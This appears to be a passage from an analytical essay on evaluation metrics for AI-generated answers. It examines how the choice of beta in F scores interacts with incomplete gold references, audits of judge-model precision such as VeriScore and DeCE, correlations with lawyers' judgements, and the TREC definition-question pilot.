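For these answers, β² = (2.22 − 1.11) ÷ (1.43 − 1.11) = 3.5, so the two scores are equal when β is about 1.87. B scores higher than A only when β is above that value. F2 ranks them correctly, but by a small margin. If B's measured precision had been 0.40 instead of 0.45, the scores would have been equal at a β of about 2.09, and F2 would have put A first.

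A crossover exists only if one answer has higher recall and the other has higher precision. If the same answer scores higher on both, the formula gives a negative β² and no choice of beta changes the order. Piérard and colleagues derive an equivalent formula for classifiers from their counts of hits, false alarms and misses. They use the median crossover value of β² over all pairs to produce the ranking halfway between precision and recall. They applied this method to about 60 programs that separate moving objects from the background in video. Across 53 videos, the halfway beta ranged from 0.29 to 22.79, and it fell between 0.5 and 2 for only 35 of them. On average, precision and recall ranked 62% of pairs the same way, so beta had no effect on the order of those pairs.

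The crossover of 1.87 is also specific to answers A and B. Another pair with the same false rejections could cross over at 1.2 or at 4, so no standard value of beta corrects for an incomplete reference in general.

### When the unlisted claims are false

Now suppose that all 11 of B's unsupported claims are false. The gold answer is the same and the judge model rejects the same claims, so the measured scores don't change. F2 still puts B ahead, 0.75 to 0.73, though more than half of B's claims are now wrong.

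The weight treats both cases the same because it acts on measured precision, which is 0.45 in both. Lowering the penalty for rejected claims lowers it for valid authorities and invented ones alike. The next table shows B's corrected scores for different numbers of correct claims among the 11 rejected. A's F1 stays at 0.79 and its F2 at 0.73.

| Correct claims among B's 11 rejected claims | B's true precision | B's true F1 | B's true F2 |
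|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

For a reader whose preferences match F1, the two answers tie if five of the 11 rejected claims are correct. B is better if more are correct, and A is better if fewer are. Using F2 to compensate for gaps in the gold answer therefore leads this reader to the right choice only if the false-rejection rate among B's unsupported claims is above 45%. An audit can measure that rate, but the F score contains no information about it.

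A reader whose preferences match F2 does not face this problem. B is better for that reader in all three rows, even if every rejected claim is false. The reader would still want to know about the false claims, but knowing would not change the choice between A and B.

### Value and reliability as grounds for beta

The second reader uses a high beta because omissions matter more to that reader. The first reader's only reason to use one is that measured recall is closer to its true value than measured precision is.

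Van Rijsbergen defines beta by the relative value of recall and precision, and Saunders and Freitas also argue from the purpose of the task. Recall matters more to a bank searching for fraud, which usually loses more from a missed fraud than from a false alarm. A laboratory that can test only a few genes needs precision more, because it wants most of its candidates to be right. Both arguments would hold if every label were known. In principle, someone could derive beta from the losses each kind of error causes.

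Yu and colleagues give two reasons for using F2, both about reliability. DeCE's recall scores followed the experts' recall judgements more closely (r = 0.80) than its precision scores followed their precision judgements (r = 0.69), and legal questions often have valid citations beyond those in the gold answer. Voorhees chose a beta of 5 for her definition questions and called the value arbitrary. She justified the emphasis on recall on the grounds that assessors had given content much more weight than organisation and that response length, her stand-in for precision, was crude.

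Combining the grounds for weighting recall in a single beta hides how much each one contributes. We therefore ask how high a beta someone who considers recall and precision equally important could justify on reliability alone.

**Bias.** If the gold answer lists a constant fraction c of the answers' correct claims, F-beta with measured precision ranks answers the same way as F1 with true precision when β = 1/√c. For someone who weights recall and true precision equally, a beta of 2 is right only if c is 0.25.

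True precision cannot exceed 1, so c also cannot be lower than measured precision unless the judge model makes mistakes. Measured precision is 0.42 for the two DeCE models above, so c is at least 0.42 and the justified beta is at most 1.54. Beta would reach 1.54 only if every claim in the answers were correct. This is a rough check because it treats a median as if it described every answer. Still, a constant bias in precision does not seem large enough to justify F2 by itself in the DeCE study. The rest of the justification would have to come from noise in precision or from the value of completeness.

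A noisy measure deserves less weight, but the correlations that Yu and colleagues cite support only a small adjustment. Suppose someone wants to predict the sum of the experts' recall and precision judgements from the two DeCE scores. If recall and precision are unrelated and vary equally, the best weights on the standardised scores are proportional to the correlations, 0.80 for recall and 0.69 for precision. Recall then gets 54% of the weight, compared with 80% in F2. An F score is not a simple sum, and recall and precision are probably related, so 54% is not a recommended weight, but it is far below the 80% that F2 uses.

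Pearson's r does not change when every score is off by the same amount. Yu and colleagues' two reasons are therefore distinct, and the correlations do not show how many valid claims are missing from the gold answers.

If c is lower for systems that write longer answers or cite less familiar sources, a higher beta reduces the unfairness to them, but it also reduces the penalty for real errors. Suppose answer B's developer can satisfy the tenth criterion by adding one supported claim and some false ones. F1 rises only if there are no more than two false claims, while F2 rises with as many as five.

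Reliability can therefore justify a higher beta than value does, but how much higher depends on c, which is usually unknown. *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) identifies the same problem for knowledge graphs, where nobody knows how many true facts are missing.

Someone who does know c has less need to change beta, because dividing measured precision by c corrects the score directly. If c is constant, this produces the same ranking as raising beta by a factor of 1/√c, and it also puts precision at the right level. If c differs between systems, each system can have its own correction, which a single beta cannot provide. Jain and colleagues derive a correction of this kind for classifiers:

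Precision = (share of the unlabelled examples that is positive × recall) ÷ share of the unlabelled examples that the classifier accepts

If 10% of the unlabelled examples are positive, recall is 0.80 and the classifier accepts 16% of the unlabelled examples, precision is 0.10 × 0.80 ÷ 0.16 = 0.50. Written answers have no fixed pool of unlabelled examples, so the formula does not transfer directly. The nearest equivalent is to have experts check a sample of the claims that the judge model rejected:

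Corrected precision = measured precision + (share of rejected claims that are correct × (1 − measured precision))

An expert would have to check 11 of answer B's claims. If nine are correct, precision rises from 0.45 to 0.90 and B beats A at every beta above zero. If none are correct, 0.45 was accurate, and the choice depends on whether the reader values completeness enough to set beta above 1.87.

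## Audits: how often precision scores reject correct claims

The reliability of a precision score depends on how many of the rejected claims are correct, and people have to check those claims to find out. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, while trying to reproduce five methods of training language models to make fewer false statements. They measured precision with VeriScore, a program that lists the checkable claims in an answer, runs a web search for each and has a judge model decide whether the top ten results support it. VeriScore uses the search results in place of a gold answer, and they can be incomplete just as a gold answer can.

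### The VeriScore audit

Six models, the untrained original and one for each training method, wrote biographies and answered other factual questions. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 of the resulting claims, 50 from each model and at most one from any answer. VeriScore had accepted half of these claims and rejected half. The researchers saw the question, the claim in context and the search results, but not VeriScore's verdict. They had to label each claim as supported, not supported or "cannot tell" from the search results alone.

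Both annotators judged 24 of the 300 not to be claims. With "cannot tell" counted as unsupported, they agreed on 203 claims. Among these, VeriScore was wrong on 3% of the claims it had accepted and 35% of those it had rejected.

The published percentages imply that about 122 of the 203 claims were acceptances and 81 were rejections. The 35% therefore represents about 28 of the 81 rejections, and sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 24% to 45%. Since the researchers had split the sample evenly between acceptances and rejections, most of the claims that dropped out must have been rejections, which people also seem to find harder to judge.

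The annotators worked from the same search results as VeriScore, so they counted the rejection of a true claim as correct if the search had found no support for it. The 35% covers only cases where the judge model missed support that was in the results. True claims rejected because the search missed the evidence are additional to that figure.

### Correcting a precision score

With both rates known, the correction is a weighted sum:

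Corrected precision = (share of accepted claims that are correct × measured precision) + (share of rejected claims that are correct × (1 − measured precision))

If 97% of accepted claims and 35% of rejected claims are correct, a measured precision of 70% gives a corrected precision of 0.97 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.78, or 78%. Sampling error in the 35% rate gives a range of about 75% to 81%. Checking only the rejected claims would have given 81%, because it would have missed the 3% of accepted claims that were wrong. The correction grows as measured precision falls. For the untrained model's biographies, the same rates raise precision from 35% to 57%.

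The calculation assumes that VeriScore's error rates were the same on the claims the annotators disagreed about as on the rest. The researchers deliberately included as many irrelevant claims as relevant ones, so the calculation also assumes that the rates don't depend on relevance. "Correct" here means supported by the search results.

Less obviously, the 35% may not apply to other systems, because the share of rejections that are mistakes depends on how many of a system's claims are supported. Suppose a judge model accepts 80% of supported claims and rejects 95% of unsupported ones. If 40% of a system's claims are supported, 12% of the judge's rejections are mistakes. If 80% are supported, 46% of the same judge's rejections are mistakes, because it sees more supported claims and fewer unsupported ones.

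*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) avoids this problem with a formula based on the judge's sensitivity (the share of correct items that it accepts) and specificity (the share of incorrect items that it rejects):

Corrected score = (measured score + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the second case above, measured precision is 0.65, and the formula gives the true precision, (0.65 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.80.

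A judge's sensitivity and specificity can also differ between the systems it marks. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), judge models marked two language models' answers to biology questions. The denominator of the formula is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. For one judge, it was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates can then rank the weaker model higher with high apparent confidence, as happened in one of Fiedler's comparisons. Comparing systems therefore requires an audit of the judge's marks for each one. Amatya and colleagues' sample is too small for that, with only about 14 agreed rejections per model.

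### Other sources of error

The judge model's mistakes are one of four things that moved precision in Amatya and colleagues' study.

| Source of error | What the researchers found | Effect on precision |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported | Too low |
| Claim extraction | Two runs produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers | Either way |
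| Judge error | 35% of rejections and 3% of acceptances were wrong | Too low on balance |
| Scoring convention | Irrelevant claims counted as correct, and answers without claims scored zero | Too high for the former, arguable for the latter |

**Missing evidence.** The researchers rechecked the biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web evidence. Precision fell by about 20 points for every model that wrote at length, though the claims had not changed. Two of the trained models moved from below the untrained one to above it, and one of them went from trailing by less than a point to a statistically significant lead. With Wikipedia passages, the annotators confirmed 76% of the judge's acceptances and 78% of its rejections, so the earlier figures of 97% and 65% are specific to one judge and one kind of evidence.

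Some claims remain open even after a more thorough search. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had professional annotators check 1,913 claims from models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. All but two of the claims had at least one candidate source, yet the evidence left 559 open. It supported 929 and refuted 250, and the other 175 were opinions and the like. Precision is 53% if the scorer counts the open claims as wrong and 79% if it leaves them out.

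How a score treats facts that the reference can't settle can also decide which system ranks higher. In Lin, Chen and colleagues' (2026) *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, language models extracted facts from documents, and the reference could not settle 10% to 19% of them. With those facts excluded, Claude Sonnet 5 had a precision of 0.53 and Qwen3.5-27B, prompted to reason first, had 0.51. Counting them as wrong widened Claude's lead to 0.46 against 0.41, while counting them as right put Qwen ahead, 0.60 to 0.59.

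Some unsettled claims turn out to be correct when someone finds the missing material. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), reviewers rechecked 20 records from an audit of AI-run research. Five that had been "unverifiable" became supported once the reviewers recovered the experiment records. The researchers had selected the 20, so five in 20 is not an estimate of how often this happens.

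VeriScore sometimes extracted bare song titles as claims and marked them supported, and it counted near-identical sentences separately. Both mistakes raise precision. *GANDR* (2026), which describes a checker for legal answers, points out that an audit can miss other extraction errors if it starts from the checker's own list of claims. Two law-trained annotators reviewed 148 of the GANDR checker's claims and disagreed with about a fifth of the warnings it had raised. They could not tell whether the checker had dropped claims from the answers, because any dropped claims would have been missing from the list they reviewed.

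VeriScore gives credit for any supported claim, even one that doesn't help to answer the question. When one model was asked about a garden designer it didn't know, it described what garden designers do in general, and most of those claims passed. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on the other questions. But the filter, also a language model, shared VeriScore's tendency to reject claims wrongly. The annotators agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one, so the real drop is probably smaller.

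Precision is undefined for an answer with no claims, because the denominator is zero. VeriScore gives such answers a zero. One training method, FAITH, produced a model that answered most questions in a word or so, and its precision on the non-biographical questions was 0.10. Excluding the answers with no claims raised it to 0.78, which implies that only about one answer in eight contained a checkable claim. The model's recall of 0.006 describes it well, while neither precision figure does. Reporting recall alongside precision therefore exposes the problem, whatever the value of beta.

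### How reliable are the experts?

An audit can be no more reliable than its labels. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested experts on long research reports written by AI systems that search the literature. They recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as control theory and public health. Each expert asked questions about topics they had published on and chose the three reports they felt most confident checking.

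About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made 120 of these 143 claims by inserting an error into a real sentence, such as reversing cause and effect. The other 23 were narrow claims that a cited source clearly supported. The experts knew that some claims were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

Working alone, the experts labeled 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Marking every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%. If the score only distinguishes supported from unsupported claims, as the paper's main results do, at least 33 of the experts' roughly 56 mistakes were false claims that they accepted. VeriScore mostly made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct claims. The planted errors were meant to be hard to spot, so the 60.8% doesn't show how well experts label ordinary claims, but it does suggest that a single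 expert reading is a weak standard for technical material.

Huang and colleagues then had the experts revise the labels over three more rounds. In each round, the experts saw the verdicts and reasons of an AI checker, usually a stronger one than before, and changed a label only if the checker had better evidence. Accuracy on the test claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The researchers had fixed the answers to these claims in advance, so the rise shows that the labels became more accurate, not merely that the experts came to agree with the AI.

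A second look does not explain the improvement either. In the first of these rounds, experts corrected a wrong label on 22.4% of the test claims after seeing a correct verdict from the checker, but they never did so when the checker was also wrong. On 2.8% of the claims, a wrong verdict led them to drop a correct label.

Huang and colleagues also ran VeriScore on the revised benchmark, where it recognised only 37% of the supported sentences. Their figures imply that about 60% of the sentences were supported and that VeriScore accepted about 30%, so more than half of its rejections were mistaken. That share is well above the 35% in Amatya and colleagues' audit. One likely reason is that a failed search now counted as an error. The researchers note that checkers of this type often default to "unsupported" when they don't find the evidence. The test was also stricter, because one failed claim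 failed the whole sentence.

The researchers next ran their own checker on older datasets. In one of these, ExpertQA, its verdicts differed from 90 of 200 expert labels. Specialists rechecked 30 of the disputed claims without seeing either verdict and found the checker correct on 28. This is strong evidence that many of the original labels were wrong, but reviewing only the disagreements can only raise the checker's score, because it skips any claim that the checker and the original expert both got wrong.

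### Repairing the reference or reweighting the score

Yu and colleagues don't report how many of the claims that DeCE rejected were valid, but they concede that precision may underestimate a model that relies on valid authorities or arguments missing from the gold answer. The two fixes they propose would have different weaknesses.

If DeCE's judge model accepted precedents equivalent to those in the gold answer, it could avoid wrongly rejecting a case that no reviewer has seen before. To do this safely, it would have to look the case up. A judge that relied on memory might accept an overruled or invented case, which would replace some false rejections with false acceptances.

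Experts could instead expand the Helpful part of the gold answer with valid authorities that DeCE often rejects, which should make false acceptances rarer. Several systems may well cite the same unlisted case, since Yu and colleagues gave all five of their systems the same retrieved documents. But a system that finds a good case the others overlook would still lose precision. Neither repair covers valid arguments that don't depend on an authority, although the concession does.

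Some evidence on how repairing a reference affects a ranking comes from another field. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark in which systems answer questions about long documents and cite passages or images from a list of 15. The benchmark accepts only certain citations, but the documents repeat facts, and in 28% of the questions an item outside the accepted set was enough to establish a required fact. The researchers used a language model to find these duplicates, had two people check a sample, and rescored 91 systems with the duplicates accepted.

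The average F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.60, and 11% of the pairwise orderings among the 65 competitive systems reversed. A fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B rose from 20th to 4th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th. The fine-tuned Qwen models cited no more than two items per question on average, and Claude cited about five. The old scoring had favoured systems that cite more items, because they are more likely to include the listed one.

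A higher beta would probably have made this ranking worse, because it would have given more weight to recall against the listed items, and that recall already favoured systems with many citations. The incomplete reference had distorted recall as well as precision, and only repairing it corrected both. Legal answers are a harder case, because nobody can give an expert a list of 15 candidates that contains every valid authority.

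Repairing a reference also takes less work than it sounds if the reference will be reused. Huang and colleagues spent more than 400 expert-hours on their benchmark, but on the test set the first round of labelling took 65.5% of the experts' time and the last round of revision took less than 6%. The number of claims that needed expert attention fell from 621 to 182.

Where a full repair isn't feasible, auditing a sample of rejected claims can still correct each system's average precision. DeCE's results indicate how large the sample would have to be. Median precision was about 0.50 for Thomson Reuters' own legal model and about 0.42 for Gemini-2.5-Pro. Suppose that these medians are averages, that all accepted claims are correct, and that 35% of the legal model's rejected claims are valid. The two models would then be equally precise if 44% of Gemini's rejected claims were valid. Reliably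 distinguishing 35% from 44% would take about 460 rejected claims from each model.

Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim to have three annotators check it. At that price the audit would cost roughly $7,000, or more if lawyers did the checking. Raising beta to 2 costs nothing, but it would favour Gemini, which has the higher recall, whether or not its extra claims are valid. The audit is worth paying for if people will use the benchmark to choose between legal AI systems.

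## Correlation with lawyers' judgements

Yu and colleagues tested how closely DeCE's scores follow lawyers' judgements, and they chose F2 partly because of the result. Four US legal experts took part, all employees of Thomson Reuters and each with at least ten years of practice or academic work. Yu and colleagues did not audit the claims that DeCE rejected.

The experts gave an overall grade to GPT-4o's answer to each of the 224 questions. For 20 of the questions, picked at random, they also judged recall and precision separately for the answers of all five models in the study, 100 answers in total. The researchers combined each pair of judgements into an F2 score, which became the main expert target. Only one expert judged each answer.

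The five models were GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3.1-405B and a smaller Llama that Thomson Reuters had trained further on legal text. Newer models have overtaken all of them, so the results are now more useful for comparing scoring methods than for choosing a model.

### DeCE and six other metrics

The team compared DeCE with these alternatives:

- BLEU and ROUGE-L measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with the gold answer.
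- The single-score judge is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to grade the whole answer from 0 to 4.
- GPTScore and G-Eval are general methods for having a language model mark text on several qualities. Here they marked precision and recall, using the same Claude model and the same gold answers as DeCE.
- RAGChecker is the claim-based method described earlier.

The table gives Pearson's r between each metric and the matching expert judgement.

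| Metric | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeCE | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| GPTScore | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| G-Eval | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.42 or 0.48 |
| RAGChecker | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Single-score judge | – | – | 0.35 |
| BLEU | – | – | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | – | – | 0.11 |

For the last three metrics, which give one score per answer, the F2 column compares that score with the experts' F2.

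DeCE's large lead on F2 comes entirely from recall, since it only ties with GPTScore on precision. Listing an answer's claims and checking them one by one correlated no better with the experts' judgements than asking the same model for a precision mark. But extracting criteria from the gold answer seems to have helped a great deal with recall. F2 gives recall a weight of 0.80, so a comparison on F2 shows DeCE at close to its best.

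A rough calculation suggests that DeCE would still come first against an F1 target, but by a much smaller margin. If the overall score is a weighted sum of standardised precision and recall, and the two are unrelated, DeCE's lead over GPTScore is about 0.23 with F2's weights and 0.12 with equal weights. The actual lead on F2 was 0.30, so the calculation is only a guide.

Part of DeCE's lead on recall may also come from a shared checklist. Yu and colleagues describe the experts' recall judgement as "criterion satisfaction". If the experts worked through the same criteria as DeCE, both had a list that GPTScore and G-Eval lacked. The 0.80 would then show that the judge model marks answers against a given list much as a lawyer does, but not that the list contains everything a lawyer would want in the answer. RAGChecker's low figure for recall has a similar explanation, because RAGChecker penalises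 answers for omitting helpful material that DeCE's criteria leave out.

### Whether DeCE measures recall better than precision

Yu and colleagues justify F2 on two grounds. Gold answers omit some valid citations, and DeCE's recall correlates more strongly with the experts' judgements than its precision does. The second reason applies only to DeCE. For GPTScore, G-Eval and RAGChecker, precision correlated more strongly than recall. By the same reasoning, those three methods should have a beta below 1, but the study scored them by F2, which puts most of the weight on recall, their weaker measure. A fairer comparison would keep the same expert target for every method and let each use the beta that suits it best.

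Even for DeCE, the difference between the recall and precision correlations is uncertain. If the 100 answers were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.72 to 0.86 for recall and 0.57 to 0.78 for precision. A simple test that treats the two correlations as coming from separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.08. DeCE's lead over GPTScore on recall is more certain, since GPTScore's interval, about 0.41 to 0.68, is entirely below DeCE's.

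The 100 answers are not independent, however, because each group of five addresses the same question and shares a gold answer. The 20 questions have only about 88 criteria in total, an average of 4.4 each. If the 100 answers carried as much information as 33 independent ones, the intervals would widen to about 0.63–0.90 for recall and 0.46–0.83 for precision.

The pooled correlation may also partly reflect differences between questions rather than between models. Across the full dataset, DeCE's average recall was 0.87 for questions about basic concepts and 0.57 for requests for a specific source. If the experts also rated answers to the second kind lower, the correlation could be high even if DeCE were poor at identifying which of five models answered a given question best, which a benchmark for comparing models needs to do. Correlations calculated within each question would test this, but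 the study reports only pooled figures.

Inconsistent marking by the experts would lower the correlations too. Suppose two experts' marks for the same answers correlated at 0.90 for recall and 0.67 for precision. DeCE's scores would then correlate with error-free marks at about 0.84 for both, and the experts' inconsistency would account for the entire reported gap. The experts may plausibly have marked precision less consistently, because they had to judge relevance as well as accuracy. The lawyers in the LeMAJ study also agreed less about relevance than about correctness.

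All four methods that measure precision had correlations between 0.62 and 0.69, which suggests a common limit. One possible cause is the gold answers, which all four used. Omissions from the gold answers may lower the precision scores of some generated answers more than others, which would lower every method's correlation and support the argument about missing citations. The other possible cause is inconsistency among the experts, which would undermine the claim that DeCE measures precision less well than recall. A second expert's marks would help to distinguish between these causes.

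Yu and colleagues used one expert per answer to cover more answers for the same cost. They estimate that a thorough review of one answer can take about 45 minutes, so a second review of all 100 would have taken roughly 75 hours. Chen and colleagues, a Thomson Reuters team that shares members with Yu's, now advise against relying on a single annotator. They recommend that experts first mark a shared batch independently, discuss their differences and revise the guidelines. After the full round of marking, the team should measure agreement and send disputed cases back. They add that this process makes DeCE's correlations meaningful, but the DeCE study had one expert per answer and did not measure agreement.

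Attorney editors at Thomson Reuters wrote the gold answers, and lawyers at the same company judged the generated ones. Colleagues may share conventions about which authorities to cite and what counts as essential, so outside lawyers might agree less with the gold answers, and therefore with DeCE.

The paper also has some small inconsistencies. G-Eval's correlation with the experts' F2 is 0.42 in the main text and 0.48 in the appendix, where its row is identical to GPTScore's. The number of overall grades is 224 in the text and 244 in the appendix. BLEU's p-value of 0.13 doesn't fit a correlation of 0.12 over 100 answers, which would give a p-value of about 0.23. None of these changes the order of the leading methods, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences between methods.

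### A target that already favours recall

The expert target is also an F2 score, so a high correlation with it can't show that 2 is the right value of beta. If a team applied the same beta to both DeCE's scores and the experts' judgements, the correlation would be 0.69 when beta was 0, the figure for precision, and would approach 0.80, the figure for recall, as beta grew. A team that chose beta to maximise this correlation could end up ignoring precision, even if lawyers considered false claims serious.

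The correlation of 0.78 shows that DeCE's F2 resembles an F2 calculated from the experts' judgements. It does not show whether lawyers weigh recall and precision as F2 does when they judge an answer. Testing this requires a target that stays fixed while beta varies, such as the overall grades. Yu and colleagues had overall grades and DeCE's precision and recall for all of GPT-4o's answers, so they could have plotted the correlation against beta, but they report only a beta of 2.

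They do report how DeCE's F2 compares with the overall grades, and the result is quite different.

| Metric | Experts' F2 (100 answers, five models) | Experts' overall grade (GPT-4o's answers) |
|---|---|---|
| DeCE F2 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Single-score judge | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The single-score judge's correlation with lawyers' overall grades is 0.13 higher than DeCE's. This comparison uses one answer per question, so the answers are not grouped as they were before. The lead would be statistically significant if the two metrics' scores correlate at about 0.3 or more. They probably do, because both metrics use the same judge model and gold answers. This result appears only in an appendix, and the abstract of Yu and colleagues' conference version gives only the comparison that DeCE wins, 0.78 to 0.35.

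In DeCE's defence, the single-score judge and the experts used the same five grades, with the same definitions, from "Irrelevant" to "Excellent", so some of their agreement comes from shared instructions. DeCE may have had a similar advantage on the other target, where the experts judged recall and precision separately. Each metric does better on the target where the experts scored answers the way it does.

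The overall grades also cover only one model. When answers are similar in quality, correlations tend to be low even if the metric is usually right. Enguehard and colleagues saw this with LeMAJ. On the company's own contract questions, LeMAJ's correctness score, once rounded down to the lawyers' scale, matched the lawyers' mark for 95% of answers, but the correlation was only 0.26. On questions from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tests, fewer scores matched (88%), but the correlation was higher, at 0.70. Nearly all the company's answers were fully correct, so a few disagreements could change the correlation a lot. The LegalBench answers varied more, partly because the researchers had added 20 wrong or partly wrong ones.

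A narrow range of quality among the GPT-4o answers can help explain why DeCE's correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.46, but not why the single-score judge had a higher correlation, since both graded the same answers.

Another possible explanation is that the single-score judge's prompt includes the documents the model retrieved, along with the question and the gold answer, while DeCE's claim-checking prompt leaves those documents out. If GPT-4o cites a valid case that the editors left out, the single-score judge can look for it in the retrieved documents, but DeCE will probably reject it. That would be a real advantage over DeCE rather than a product of the shared rubric. One way to test this is to add the same documents to DeCE's claim-checking prompt and see whether its correlation with the overall grades rises.

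LeMAJ's F1 score also correlated only modestly with lawyers' overall marks for relevance, which took account of omissions. The correlation was 0.37 on the company's questions and 0.35 on LegalBench. Both are lower than DeCE's 0.46, but LeMAJ worked without gold answers. In both studies, scores built from separate claims or criteria had correlations with lawyers' broader judgements well below 0.78, so that figure should not be quoted as DeCE's general agreement with lawyers.

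### The trade-off between models

DeCE ranks the five models differently on recall and precision. Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1 led on recall, while the legal Llama model had the highest median precision. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B were in between on both.

An answer with Gemini's median recall of about 1 and median precision of about 0.42 has an F1 of 0.59 and an F2 of 0.78. An answer with the legal model's median precision of about 0.50 would need recall above 0.72 to score higher on F1, and above 0.91 to score higher on F2. With a recall of 0.80, for example, it would score higher on F1 (0.62 against 0.59) but lower on F2 (0.71 against 0.78). Medians do not describe any particular answer, so this comparison doesn't establish which model would have the higher average, but it does show that the choice between F1 and F2 could determine whether a benchmark favours the specialised model or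 the general one.

Yu and colleagues take the low precision to mean that larger models give more comprehensive but "occasionally inaccurate" answers. A median precision of 0.42 means that, in half of the answers, at least 58% of the claims had no support in the gold answer. If all those claims were inaccurate, errors would be much more frequent than "occasionally" suggests.

The single-score judge's grades give some reason to think that many of the rejected claims were acceptable. It rated 71.3% of Gemini's answers "Excellent", which the rubric defines as fully correct and comprehensive. Since half of Gemini's answers had a precision of about 0.42 or less, at least a fifth must have had both an "Excellent" grade and a precision that low. For those answers, either the single-score judge missed serious faults or DeCE rejected correct claims. The same Claude model made both judgements, but with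 different prompts and evidence. I treat this only as a hint that DeCE rejected correct claims, because the judge's grades had a correlation of only 0.59 with the experts' grades.

The single-score judge ranked Gemini first, with an average grade of 3.56 out of 4, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 3.42 and GPT-4o with 3.21. It rated only 17.0% of the legal model's answers "Excellent". This order resembles the recall ranking, partly because the rubric reserves "Excellent" for answers that include all the Required Information. A model that often misses one criterion will therefore seldom get the top grade, however precise it is.

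Differences between states are just as hard to interpret. Average precision was 0.55 on Ohio questions and 0.38 on New York questions. Yu and colleagues attribute New York's low figure to unsupported or outdated citations. New York may also have more case law, and so more valid authorities for an editor to leave out. Lawyers would have to read the rejected citations to tell which explanation is right.

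More recent models do not all show the same trade-off. Chen and colleagues tested legal research reports for completeness and for factuality, measured by checking claims against the report's cited sources. Among the larger models, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on both, with 0.89 for completeness and 0.86 for factuality, so it would rank first in that group on an F score combining the two, whatever the value of beta. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.69 for completeness and 0.82 for factuality, the reverse of the pattern that DeCE found for Gemini-2.5-Pro. The two studies differ in their models, task and definition of precision, so the change can't be attributed to the models alone.

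### How experts weigh completeness and accuracy

Chen and colleagues also asked experts more directly which quality had been most important to their overall impression of each of 72 research reports by four models. The resulting weights were roughly 40% for completeness, 35% for factuality, 20% for relevance and 5% for coherence.

If recall stands for completeness and precision for factuality, recall gets 53% of their combined weight. DeCE's precision is also meant to cover relevance, and including that lowers recall's share to 42%. These shares correspond to a beta of about 1.07 and 0.85, while F2 gives recall 80%. The conversion is loose, because the experts were not choosing weights for a harmonic mean. Chen and colleagues also note that the most important quality was often the one with the most damaging flaws. The weights therefore depend on what those four models did badly, and the experts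 would probably have put more weight on factuality if they had judged a model that invented more cases. Still, the weights don't support favoring recall as strongly as F2 does.

Lawyers' ratings of whole AI systems might seem to favour recall more clearly. In a blind study, 35 attorney editors at Thomson Reuters compared the company's own system with five competitors on 2,009 legal tasks. On a 100-point scale, the company's system led each competitor by 5.1 to 9.5 points on completeness and by 5.7 to 9.1 points on usefulness. On legal soundness, it ranged from 1.2 points behind a competitor to 2.4 points ahead. Chen and colleagues conclude that the system's advantage comes mainly from more complete and useful answers rather than more correct ones.

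That describes the advantage fairly, but it doesn't mean that lawyers care less about soundness. Across the five comparisons, the lead in usefulness correlated at 0.90 with the difference in soundness and at 0.68 with the lead in completeness. Five comparisons are far too few to establish which matters more. All the systems scored between about 85 and 92 on soundness, so soundness could not separate them much. A system that often gave unsound advice might well lose its lead in usefulness, however complete its answers were.

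## Assessors' rankings: the TREC definition questions

Yu and colleagues compared lawyers' overall grades with F scores at only one beta. In her 2003 pilot study for TREC, Voorhees compared overall grades with F scores at three betas, and the scores at the highest beta, 5, agreed best with the grades. TREC then used a beta of 5 in a full evaluation, where long, unselective answers scored very well. It lowered beta to 3 the next year.

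### The pilot study

The pilot had 25 questions, such as "What is mold?" and "Who is Colin Powell?". Six research teams entered eight systems, labelled A to H. Each system returned a list of text fragments from news articles, with the most important first. The responses had no length limit, but the teams knew that irrelevant material would lower their scores.

Two assessors, one of whom had written the question, judged every answer independently. In a first round, each gave the answer two marks out of ten, one for content and one for organisation. The content mark was high if the answer contained most of what it should and little that was misleading. The organisation mark was high if the important information came first and little was irrelevant. A formula then combined the two marks into a holistic grade, with much more weight on content.

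In a second round, the assessor listed the nuggets for each question, drawing on the question author's own definition and on all the systems' answers. The assessor then picked out the vital nuggets, which a good definition must contain. Later TREC papers call the others "okay", meaning worth including but not necessary. Recall is the share of vital nuggets that the answer contains. As with DeCE's Helpful Information, an answer loses nothing by including or omitting an okay nugget.

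Precision was harder to measure, because it requires a count of all the facts in an answer. Voorhees asks how many facts are in the fragment "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'". In an earlier trial, assessors had found this kind of counting unworkable. But she still needed precision, because a system that returned the entire collection of articles would have had perfect recall.

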